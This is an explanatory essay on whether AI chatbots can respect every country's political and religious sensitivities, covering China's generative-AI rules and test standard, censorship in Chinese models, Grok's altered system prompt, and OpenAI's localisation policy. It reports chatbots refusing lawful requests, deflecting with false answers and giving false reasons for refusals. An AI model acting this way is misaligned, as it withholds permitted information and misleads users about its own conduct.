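# Whether AI chatbots can respect the political and religious sensitivities of every country

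## National sensitivities and how a chatbot's answers are shaped

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek answer questions and write text on request, and people in nearly every country use them. They run on a small number of foundation models, which are large language models (LLMs) that a company trains for general use and on which it and others build many products. Governments, religions and publics around the world disagree about what people may say. In the United Kingdom, for example, a request for a flyer criticising the king, to hand out at a protest, is lawful and ordinary. In Thailand, the lèse-majesté law punishes insults to the monarch with three to fifteen years in prison. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested this request for its study *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Testers sent it from Australia, where neither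 country's law applies, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined, citing the Thai law.

Whether the same few models can respect all these differences at once depends partly on what the objectors want and partly on how a chatbot works.

### Four kinds of sensitivity

A sensitivity is a subject on which a state, a religious group or the public objects to certain statements, whether or not a law forbids them. There are four kinds, and each requires something quite different from a chatbot.

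Some countries, including Thailand and democracies such as Germany, make certain statements a crime. German law punishes Holocaust denial with up to five years in prison, while the US Constitution protects it. However, written law is a poor guide to the limits people face in practice. UNESCO counts 160 countries where defamation is still a crime, and the Oversight Board points out that many of them hardly enforce such laws.

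A government may also want a particular position stated as fact. A chatbot can comply with a ban by keeping quiet, but to satisfy this demand it has to state the position. Beijing's position, for example, is that Taiwan is part of China, which Taiwan's government rejects.

Religious taboos apply to believers wherever they live. Many Muslims object to any picture of the Prophet Muhammad, even a respectful one, and even in countries where such pictures are legal.

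Other sensitivities rest on public feeling rather than law. In 2023 Warner Bros. apologised after its American social media account for *Barbie* replied warmly to jokes that paired the film with a mushroom cloud. Japanese audiences were angry, though no Japanese law forbade the jokes.

One subject can fall under several of these headings, and a single government can treat two subjects differently. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) separates topics that Chinese censors suppress outright, such as protests and dissidents, from topics that people may discuss if they keep to the official view, such as Taiwan and ethnic minorities.

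### Where an answer takes shape

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to calculate from the preceding text the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. A company can influence a chatbot's answers through the text the model learns from, the training that follows, the instructions that accompany each conversation, and the software around the model.

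Training data is the first influence on a chatbot's answers, and governments can affect it without asking AI companies for anything. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. More than 3.1 million of the Chinese documents (1.64%) shared long passages with the state's material, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The researchers then gave an open model, Llama 2 13b, extra training on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Extra training on ordinary Chinese web text moved the answers in the same direction, but less far.

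Developers can counter a government's influence on training data by choosing what to leave out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, explains why its makers filtered out Russian state propaganda. Russian law penalises public support for gay and transgender rights, so Russian-language web pages on the subject lean heavily towards the view the state allows. Filtering them is also a political decision by the developer.

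In the next stage, post-training, the company shows the model examples of good replies, collects human judgements about which of several answers is better, and adjusts the weights accordingly. This is the developer's most direct way to teach a model to decline a subject or recite a position. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) argues that post-training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and that the model was never neutral because it had already absorbed the slant and gaps of its training data. The paper therefore rejects the idea, which people often hold, that post-training is a removable cover over a neutral model.

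The system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that the company places ahead of the user's question in every conversation, and the company can change it without retraining the chatbot. On 14 May 2025 someone altered the prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. For several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted, in a statement that IT-Online printed, that the change had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". The company had offered a similar explanation in February, as The Decoder (2025) noted. After the May incident, it began to publish its prompts.

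Evidence about other companies' instructions is weaker. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes a study in which the reasoning text of Alibaba's Qwen contained a directive to keep answers on China "positive and constructive" and answers on the United States neutral. Because a model's account of its own rules is unreliable, this may be a real instruction, or it may equally be a tendency from post-training that the model phrases as an instruction.

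Filters are separate programs that check the question before it reaches the model, or the answer before the user has read it. Lin writes that filters in DeepSeek's official app interrupt or overwrite replies on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will help with propaganda campaigns, found that the Chinese company Moonshot blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before its model Kimi K3 produced any text. Filters can also react to a passing mention of a sensitive subject. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), two Chinese companies' filters rejected questions about the clothing firm Ralph Lauren because its annual report mentioned business disruption from protests in Hong Kong.

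### What a downloaded model carries with it

Many Chinese models, and some Western ones, are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the files and run them on their own machines. The effects of training data and post-training are stored in the weights, so they come with the download. The company's hidden instructions and filters stay on its servers, and whoever runs a copy can add different ones or none. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a restriction on the server affects only that company's service, while one in the weights affects every copy and every product built on it.

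The financial test shows that whether a chatbot answers can depend on the server. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions as "high risk" when the testers used Moonshot's own connection, but answered all of them when the testers sent identical requests to the same company's systems through an intermediary.

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-documented case of a restriction built into a model's weights. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that the restriction persisted in privately run copies. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, the model replied that Taiwan "has always been an inalienable part of China's sacred territory", and it declined to discuss the significance of Tiananmen Square. US government testers got a milder result when they ran a later DeepSeek model, V3.1, from its weights. It matched misleading Communist Party talking points in 5% of English answers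 and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The gap between languages was much wider for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Moonshot model, which matched about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025).

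Restrictions in a model's weights can be changed, however. Lin describes groups that retrained R1 on factual answers to the questions it had avoided, and others that edited or removed the weights most closely tied to the restrictions. Both methods preserved most of the model's ability. It is less clear whether restrictions pass to a new model through distillation, which means training it on an older model's answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Naseh and colleagues' finding that R1's restrictions did pass on. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that the San Francisco company CTGT found the opposite. In CTGT's test, the DeepSeek teacher model's answer was that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps in China, while the student model's answer described the camps. CTGT tested one pair of models and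 did not establish why the restriction failed to carry over. A new model may therefore inherit restrictions, but this looks far from automatic.

With a closed model, outsiders cannot take the layers apart at all. A test through the company's service measures all four together.

### Refusal and deflection

Restrictions can appear as refusals, which openly decline the request, or as deflections, which look like answers but evade the question, omit information or change the subject. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) calls these hard and soft censorship. Noels, Bied and colleagues asked 14 models about political figures, using the six official languages of the United Nations, and sorted the refusals by form. An error message, or an identical denial in reply to very different questions, suggests a filter. A newly worded refusal, which may not recur when someone repeats the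 question, suggests post-training. The form is only a clue, but outsiders have little other evidence of the cause when a model is closed.

Deflection is harder to detect. Pan and Xu found three patterns of it in Chinese models. One reply disputed the premise, stating that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Another, on internet censorship, omitted the Great Firewall and said the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". A third described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Any one of these answers might be an ordinary error. Models from outside China also gave completely inaccurate answers to 6 to 10% of the same questions, so evidence of political restriction has to come from comparing Chinese models with others.

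Counting only refusals can miss nearly all of a chatbot's political restrictions, so a falling refusal rate does not prove that a model has become more open. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 English prompts that triggered R1's restrictions but did not trigger refusals in three American models. R1 gave a stock pro-China reply to 97.3% of them and openly refused 2.7%. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that successive generations of Qwen also shifted from refusals toward slanted answers. By Qwen3.5, outright refusals on a set of sensitive Chinese subjects had dropped to zero, while the slant of the answers had reached the top of the scale. The set held only 16 prompts, however, and two of the replies were brief scripts that came close to refusals.

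Counting refusals can also overstate censorship, because models refuse many requests for safety reasons. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) uses the word censorship only for refusals that stem from political sensitivity. Naseh and colleagues examined an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them, since many asked for something harmful.

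### How a chatbot differs from a social network

Governments and internet companies have argued over national limits for two decades, mostly about posts. When a state objects to a user's post, the network can hide it in that country and leave it up elsewhere, a practice called geo-blocking. A chatbot company has no existing post to hide, because its own system writes the text only when someone asks. Liu and colleagues point out that restrictions on a chatbot apply to requests instead of items, so they must account for every possible phrasing. They also affect tasks that the moderation of posts never did, such as translating a letter or organising a meeting.

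A search engine can list a page about Taiwan from Beijing above one from Taipei and leave the reader to compare them, but a chatbot gives one answer. Even an answer that reports both positions reflects a choice of order, emphasis and name for the island.

A chatbot can also answer the same question differently each time, because the model supplies probabilities and the software usually draws from them with some randomness. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a protest flyer against Japan's then prime minister in three of the Oversight Board's five attempts. A regulator who sees one acceptable answer therefore learns little about the next. Because answers vary, Pan and Xu put each of their questions to each model in 100 separate conversations.

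Finally, Liu and colleagues observe that only the person who asked sees a chatbot's refusal, whereas other people can notice and count deleted posts. The chatbot may also give that person a false reason for refusing. In the Oversight Board's test, several models cited a rule against criticising any world leader, then criticised other leaders on request.

### Four views and four points of dispute

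People disagree about what companies and states should do about this. One view, which China has written into its regulations, is that each state should set the limits for chatbots on its territory and companies should apply them. Supporters of localisation want companies themselves to adapt a chatbot's language, content and limits to each country. Others would hold every chatbot to a single human-rights standard, international law's limits on restricting speech, which are set out chiefly in Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A fourth group hopes to avoid national versions, arguing that one careful answer that sets out who believes what can satisfy every country.

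These views differ on questions that evidence can help settle. Can a chatbot meet one country's demands without violating another's? Can a restriction block the statements it targets without blocking related ones? Can a company apply a country's rules only to that country's users? Do restrictions made for one country change the answers that people receive in others?

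## The view that the state sets the limits, as in China

China has turned the view that each state sets the limits into rules that engineers can test a model against. The rules specify the number of test questions and the percentage a model must get right.

### The government's case

The case for this view begins with sovereignty. At an internet conference in Wuzhen in December 2015, President Xi Jinping said countries should respect each other's right to choose their own "model of cyber regulation", according to CNN's *Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2015). The South China Morning Post's *World Internet Conference 2015* (2015) reported that he also rejected "internet hegemony" and interference in other countries' affairs. If he is right, an American company that answers Chinese users by American standards is imposing one country's preferences on another.

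In theory, the principle also binds Chinese companies. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls on AI suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws". A Chinese chatbot in Germany should therefore follow German law on Holocaust denial, just as an American chatbot in China should follow Chinese law.

The government also appeals to social stability. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that "hostile forces" were using generative AI to spread political rumours and stir up conflict cheaply and on a large scale. He called this "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security", as translated in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). According to Chen, more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June. But his argument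 is about people who mass-produce propaganda, so it is a weaker reason to restrict what a chatbot tells one curious person in private.

The "core socialist values" are an official list of twelve that the Communist Party adopted in 2012, including prosperity, democracy, harmony, freedom and patriotism. Few people anywhere would object to most of these words, but what a chatbot may say depends on how the regulations interpret them.

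The government does not want these aims to hold back its AI industry. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) describes development and security as twin goals, and cites the legal scholar Liming Wang's view that China's greatest danger is falling behind technologically. Chen also includes both goals, calling innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement" (translated by Cowhig, 2026). The rules also try to prevent chatbots from refusing every awkward question, which would satisfy the censors but make the chatbots of little use to anyone else.

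### The 2023 Interim Measures

The main regulation is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven government bodies issued it, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Zou and Zhang call it the first legally binding instrument in the world aimed specifically at generative AI. AGORA (2023), an archive of AI laws, has the text in English.

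Article 4 requires companies and users to uphold the core socialist values. It bans them from generating content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism or undermines "social stability". The ban also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". Other clauses deal with discrimination, copyright, privacy and reputation, concerns that regulators in many countries would share.

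Article 9 of the Measures holds a chatbot company responsible as the producer of whatever its model writes. Chinese law had usually held a platform liable for a user's post only if the platform knew, or should have known, that the post was illegal. Some commentators find the new duties too onerous and bad for the industry's development. Zou and Zhang accept that the user's request also shapes the answer, but they defend the rule, arguing that the company contributed directly to the text by training the model.

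A company that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. It must also warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law with its service, and report them. Companies that violate the Measures face penalties under existing laws on cybersecurity and data. If those laws do not cover a violation, officials can issue warnings or order corrections, and in serious cases they can suspend the service.

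The Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. They do not cover a university or company that uses a model internally, so a laboratory may in principle run an unrestricted model for its own researchers. The April 2023 draft would have covered internal uses too, and given companies three months to retrain a model that produced unlawful content. Regulators dropped both provisions after public consultation, which Zou and Zhang take as evidence that companies and academics have some influence over the rules.

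For services based abroad, Article 20 lets the CAC have other agencies take "technical measures" if a service does not meet Chinese requirements.

### Registration before release

Article 17 requires a company to complete a security assessment and a filing before launching any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover general chatbots. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that the company must make two filings, one with the central CAC for its algorithm and one with the CAC's provincial office for its generative AI service.

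Bit Wise writes in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that the company hands over its rules for labelling training examples, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The company normally runs the tests itself. Officials then get access to the model before its release and run their own tests, so the company needs good results on its own tests, but those results are not enough.

Officials can also expect more than the published minimum. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions, while the standard requires at least 2,000. It also recommends that models refuse at least 97% of forbidden questions, while the standard requires at least 95%. Bit Wise reported this advice when the standard was a draft, but the final text kept both minimums.

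By 28 February 2026, 796 generative AI services had completed the filing, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Another 481 applications had completed a simpler local registration for products built on a model that another company has already filed. Beijing alone had 216 filed models and had cut the average wait to two months, according to a city government press conference reported in *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The wait can therefore delay a launch, but the filing requirement has not kept the market small.

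### What the national standard tests

The Measures give little detail on how a company can prove that its model upholds socialist values. National standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, provides that detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published a full translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The "T" in the standard's name means that it is recommended and not legally binding in itself. But according to its text, it supports filing and testing, so a company that ignores it would have trouble registering. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, as did universities and a research institute of the police ministry.

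An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight come under violations of the core socialist values. They closely follow Article 4 and run from subversion, separatism and harm to the national image to terrorism, pornography and false information.
- Nine are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, nationality, gender or age.
- Five are commercial, such as copyright infringement and leaks of trade secrets.
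- Seven concern other people's rights, including privacy, reputation and health.
- Two apply to specialised services such as medical advice, where an answer may be badly inaccurate or simply useless.

The company must check for these risks before it collects text from a source, such as a website. It checks a random sample and must leave the source out if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a phrase that covers the first four groups, or 29 of the 31 risks. After collection, the company samples again with the same limit, then filters everything that remains. It may use foreign data in a "reasonable" combination with domestic data. The Chinese word used for "foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

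The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it at least once a week. The library needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks under socialist values and at least 100 for each form of discrimination. Those minimums total 2,500, so the company chooses which risks most of its keywords cover. The library need not include any keywords for privacy, business fraud or the other remaining risks. Bit Wise concludes that political control is the regulators' priority, although the 200-keyword minimum applies to terrorism and pornography as well as subversion.

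The company then writes three banks of test questions and updates them at least once a month. The first has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and tests whether the model's answers are acceptable. The second has at least 500 questions the model must refuse, including at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The third has at least 500 that it must not refuse. Tests use random samples from these banks.

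| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
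| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, before other software processes it, so a company cannot reach it with a filter alone and has to change the training data or the post-training. These restrictions remain in the model when it is downloaded, even though the standard covers services in China.

Once the service is running, the company must use keywords or similar tools to check what users type, and must suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. Models that run on a phone need their own keyword filter, which updates whenever the phone is online, and must keep logs that the phone can upload or export. The CAC announced in July 2026 that seven such phone services had completed their filing, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly AI bulletin of the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

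How faithfully companies follow these rules is uncertain. CSET's introduction expresses doubt that officials can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. Bit Wise reports an anonymous Beijing engineer's suggestion that a company could train on forbidden data and hide it. Test results are harder to fake because officials can ask the model their own questions.

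### Questions a chatbot must answer

The standard requires a model to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal content, and says "all other questions shall be answered". The must-answer bank tests this on the subjects a cautious company would be most tempted to avoid. It must include at least 20 questions each on China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", and on gender, age, occupation and health.

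A chatbot can therefore fail by declining to answer questions about China's political system. If it declined all 20 or more of them, it would use up much of its 5% allowance for refusals and might exceed it, depending on how many were in the sample.

The chatbot's answer must also pass the general test, which it fails if it harms the national image or undermines national unity, so an honest but critical account of one-party rule could fail. The standard does not include model answers, and the company writes its own questions, many of which may be harmless, such as how many provinces China has. On contested subjects, though, the two tests together make the official line the safest answer.

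A chatbot can have little room to discuss China's heroic martyrs. A 2018 law forbids people to distort, defame or deny the deeds of officially recognised heroes. Even before then, a court had ruled against a writer whose blog post questioned the official story of five soldiers celebrated as heroes of the Second World War. The legal scholar Ge Chen describes the law and the ruling in the China chapter of *"That Violates My Policies"*, a report led by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025). A chatbot has to answer questions about such heroes, but the company takes a legal risk if the chatbot repeats a historian's doubts about them.

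The rules may also encourage deflection. The standard does not define "refusal", so a company could plausibly count a vague or evasive reply as an answer. Such a reply would help the model pass the must-answer test without offending anyone. Researchers would have to test Chinese models to find out whether they actually behave this way.

A company whose chatbot deals only with a specialised subject, such as tax, may leave unrelated subjects out of its must-answer bank, but it then has to reflect them in its must-refuse bank. A general chatbot may therefore have to answer a question about Chinese history that a tax chatbot must decline.

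### What the error limits allow

The effect of the 95% and 5% limits depends on how many questions are forbidden. Suppose people send a chatbot 1,000,000 questions and it must refuse 10,000 of them, or 1%. If it refuses 95% of the forbidden questions, it stops 9,500 and lets 500 through. If it also refuses 5% of the other 990,000, it turns away 49,500 legitimate questions.

The chatbot has then refused 59,000 questions, about five in six of them by mistake. Legitimate questions vastly outnumber forbidden ones, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrong refusals. Wrong refusals would outnumber right ones unless the chatbot refused less than 1% of legitimate questions.

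Chatbots may wrongly refuse far fewer ordinary questions than this. The 5% limit applies to a chosen set of test questions, which concentrates on subjects close to the forbidden ones. People mostly ask chatbots about homework, recipes or code, which a model has little reason to refuse. If only 50,000 of the legitimate questions were on sensitive subjects and the 5% applied to those alone, the chatbot would wrongly refuse 2,500. Those refusals would almost entirely affect people asking about politics, history and ethnicity.

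The test can also make a model look better than it is. The company writes the questions and can train the model on similar ones, and Bit Wise points out that the tests include no deliberate attempts to trick the model into a forbidden answer. The sample of 300 questions is also small. A model that wrongly refuses 7% of such questions would still have about a one in ten chance of passing by staying within the limit of 15 wrong refusals.

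### Suspensions, corrections and enforcement in 2026

There are few publicly known cases of a Chinese company withdrawing a chatbot over a political answer, and the clearest came before the Interim Measures. In August 2017 Tencent removed two chatbots, BabyQ and Microsoft's XiaoBing, from its messaging service QQ. According to press reports at the time, BabyQ had answered "no" when a user asked whether it loved the Communist Party, and XiaoBing had said that its "China dream" was to go to America.

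In February 2023 ChatYuan, an early Chinese rival to ChatGPT, went offline within days of its launch. Users had been sharing an answer in which it called Russia's invasion of Ukraine a war of aggression, a term China's government does not use for it. The main evidence that this answer led to the suspension is the timing.

Since registration began, the known cases have looked more like corrections. In August 2024 the founder of the security company Qihoo 360 apologised after a children's smartwatch gave an answer that insulted Chinese people's intelligence and cast doubt on China's historic inventions. He said the answer had come from the web, not from the company's AI model.

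The causes of launch delays are harder to identify. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, two weeks after the Measures took effect. The delay shows that approval mattered to the launch, but the chatbot's political answers may not have been the cause, since the approval system itself was new.

Enforcement intensified in 2026, which China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes to labelling requirements for AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January. Its Article 20 commits the state to promoting AI and strengthening "risk monitoring and assessment", in Cowhig's translation of a *Guangming Daily* article. Rules for AI services that imitate humans followed on 15 July. Major developers had already begun to switch off their AI characters,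 according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Китай ужесточает контроль над ИИ* (2026).

The CAC also ran a national campaign against the misuse of AI. By September it had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The companies behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, four of the best-known chatbots, tightened their review of training data and answers. The cases that the CAC described publicly involved impersonation of public figures or AI characters with sexual content, and none involved a chatbot's answer about politics.

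That absence has two plausible explanations. Testing before release may prevent most political answers that officials would punish, or officials may deal with them privately, since publicising a penalty would also publicise the answer. The public record does not show which is the main reason.

More rules are likely. The CAC issued a new AI governance framework in September, though Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that it is guidance, not law. Merits & Tree reports that China's planning agency has said it will speed up work on a general AI law.

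### Whom the rules protect

Critics object that the rules protect the ruling party rather than the public. Ge Chen argues that they extend the party's control of speech to a new technology and build censorship into the design of the models. Article 35 of China's constitution promises freedom of speech, but Chen writes that no Chinese court has ever weighed that right against another interest. Terms such as "public order" are vague enough for officials to stretch, and prosecutors have brought defamation cases against people who criticised Mao Zedong, Xi Jinping or the party. China has signed but never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

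Defenders reply that the public needs order before it can enjoy freedom. Xi made this argument in 2015 when he said, "Freedom is what order is meant for, and order is the guarantee for freedom." Fortune (2015) reported the remark alongside the case of Pu Zhiqiang, a civil rights lawyer who then faced up to eight years in prison for seven social media posts.

Supporters of this view can also point to harms that have nothing to do with the party. In the article that Cowhig translated, the law professor Zou Xuegeng emphasizes fraud by criminals who use AI to copy a person's face or voice. The 2026 campaign against impersonation and sexual material addresses similar harms, as does much of the standard. Rules against discrimination, leaks of personal data and bad medical advice protect ordinary users under any government.

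That reply is convincing for the bans on fraud and ethnic hatred, but not for the ban on harming the national image or the pressure to give the official line on the political system. It justifies those only if the party's security and the public's interest are the same thing, which the critics dispute. Similarly, the appeal to sovereignty gives foreign companies a reason to defer to Beijing, but it gives Chinese citizens no reason to accept limits they had no part in setting.

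The rules also give citizens few ways to contest those limits. Users can complain to the company, or to the regulator if a service breaks the rules. But Zou and Zhang found no procedure in the Measures for appealing a company's unreasonable restrictions on a user. The closest thing to a protection against excessive refusals is the 5% limit in the national standard, and the company chooses which questions count towards it.

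## The view that companies should adapt chatbots to each country

Supporters of localisation would let companies decide how a chatbot should differ between countries, rather than officials, as in China. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published rules on how far it will adapt the chatbot, but a project in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) may make those rules hard to follow.

### The case for adapting

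Most countries cannot build a leading model. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) compares AI to electricity and argues that most governments can only choose how to adapt a model that someone else has built. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells adapted systems through its OpenAI for Countries programme. But the premise is widely shared. Albergotti (2026) writes in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that only the United States and China can build the most advanced models.

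A chatbot with no local version still follows somebody's norms. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, instructs ChatGPT to take no side on whether euthanasia should be legal but to state clearly that slavery is wrong. Many people would agree with both instructions, but a company in San Francisco decided which moral questions ChatGPT should treat as settled.

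A factual answer can also contain a foreign judgement. One sample question in the Spec is about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The answer that OpenAI marks as a violation suggests that modern courts should probably replace the jirga. The preferred answer explains why communities value jirgas and mentions the human-rights criticism of some rulings. This example supports the complaint about foreign defaults, but not necessarily the proposal to adapt chatbots to each country, since OpenAI corrected the fault with a rule for all users rather than an Afghan version.

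Supporters also argue that a company that ignores local law may lose access to the country, leaving people there with something worse. Google opened a censored search engine in China in 2006 and told users when it had removed results. In 2010 it stopped censoring and sent users to its Hong Kong site. Baidu, a Chinese search engine that censors its results, came to dominate the market. OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator, and restored it after adding privacy information and age checks.

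Albergotti points out, however, that users under strict censorship could turn to open models that run on their own devices without restrictions. Those models are usually weaker than commercial chatbots, but they reduce the harm a company does by leaving a country. A company that never leaves also gives up its bargaining power, because a government that expects it to accept every demand has little reason to moderate them.

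### OpenAI's limits on localisation

Under OpenAI's localisation policy, published on 6 February 2026, some limits apply everywhere its models are used, including in versions made for governments. Nobody may use the models for severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, to manipulate or exclude people on a large scale, or in ways that erode participation in civic life. OpenAI also commits to protecting privacy.

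The remaining promises cover only the products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ordinary ChatGPT. In the Model Spec, OpenAI encourages but does not require developers, and organisations that subscribe to ChatGPT, to follow the same principles.

| Commitment | OpenAI's consumer products | Versions run by developers or organisations |
|---|---|---|
| No severe harms, such as persecution or mass surveillance | Binding | Binding |
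| No large-scale manipulation or exclusion, and no erosion of civic participation | Binding | Binding |
| Protection of users' privacy | Binding | Binding |
| Easy access to reliable information that bears on safety | Binding | Optional |
| The same substance and balance of facts in every country | Binding, except where the law requires otherwise | Optional |
| A notice when the company omits or adds content | Binding | Optional |

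OpenAI's reasons for the difference are that the principles may not suit every product and that anyone who wants an unaltered chatbot can use ChatGPT. The Spec allows a developer, for example, to build a debating partner that always argues against affirmative action, and it acknowledges that the user may not know about the developer's instruction. A government that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models has much the same freedom.

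The central promise is that localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". A ChatGPT adapted for Morocco could answer in Moroccan Arabic and address people more formally, but it would have to give the same facts about a protest in Rabat, with the same emphasis, as ChatGPT gives a user in Canada.

Chatbots can keep facts the same across countries more easily than they can keep balance the same. The Spec asks ChatGPT to give each view attention according to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", and acceptance varies by country. Hereditary rule, for example, has far more support in the Gulf than in the United States. If ChatGPT measures acceptance worldwide, it gives every user the same balance but may misjudge what people in a user's country believe. If it measures acceptance locally, the balance differs between countries,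 which OpenAI has promised will not happen.

The rules also protect users better against slanted answers than against a chatbot that avoids a subject. Under one of the Spec's rules, no topic is off limits. For example, if a user asks about Tiananmen Square, OpenAI counts it as a violation to decline the question or to describe the square's monuments and parades without mentioning the 1989 massacre. But this rule is only a "guideline", the lowest of the Spec's five levels of authority, and the ban on overriding rules through localisation covers only the levels above. Read literally, the ban would let a local version avoid a subject altogether. Another rule forbids the chatbot to steer users by refusing to discuss controversial topics, but it concerns an agenda of the chatbot's "own", so OpenAI could argue that it does not apply when a government requests the refusal.

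### Legal exceptions and notices to users

Local law can override the promise about facts. The Spec exempts legal compliance from the ban, and OpenAI's policy allows for content "omitted due to legal requirements". OpenAI promises to tell the user in each affected response what type of information it removed and why, without revealing the information, and to identify anything it adds.

Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asks about gay rights might see a message that the request violates the country's law. The user would then know that the law is the reason for the refusal and could look elsewhere. Researchers could also count such messages, which is hard to do with deflections.

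The notice is harder to deliver for some restrictions than for others. A filter can attach a message whenever it blocks something, but OpenAI would have to train a model that has learned in post-training to leave out a fact to announce the omission. Chatbots do not do this reliably. The Oversight Board found several that gave false reasons for refusing. A government might also object to the notice, since telling users that information about the ruling family is missing reveals that it exists. OpenAI's policy does not cover laws that ban the notice.

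These promises suit a state that wants chatbots to avoid a subject better than one that wants them to state its official line as fact. OpenAI could add a government's position to an answer, but it would have to label it, and a labelled statement is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts the government. A company that kept OpenAI's promises would struggle to meet China's standard, which pushes chatbots to give the official line as their own answer. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China.

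The rules seem to have changed little since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates to the Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026, which deal mainly with teenage users, false premises in questions and the limits of what a model can do. Neither entry mentions localisation, though the August one includes "a few other small changes".

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) restates one of the company's commitments more narrowly, promising never to use the system prompt to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. That wording does not cover post-training, where users have to rely on the broader rule about localisation. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can teach unintended behaviour. It has released tests that measure how well they follow it. Running those tests on a local version and the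 global one would be better evidence than the policy is that localisation had left the facts unchanged.

### The version for the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti reported that the company was working on a ChatGPT for the UAE with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and the country's national security adviser. According to people familiar with the project, the companies wanted to adapt the chatbot to the local language, political outlook and limits on speech. OpenAI officials said this version was for the government's own use. The public would keep the global ChatGPT, with changes only where Emirati law prohibits content.

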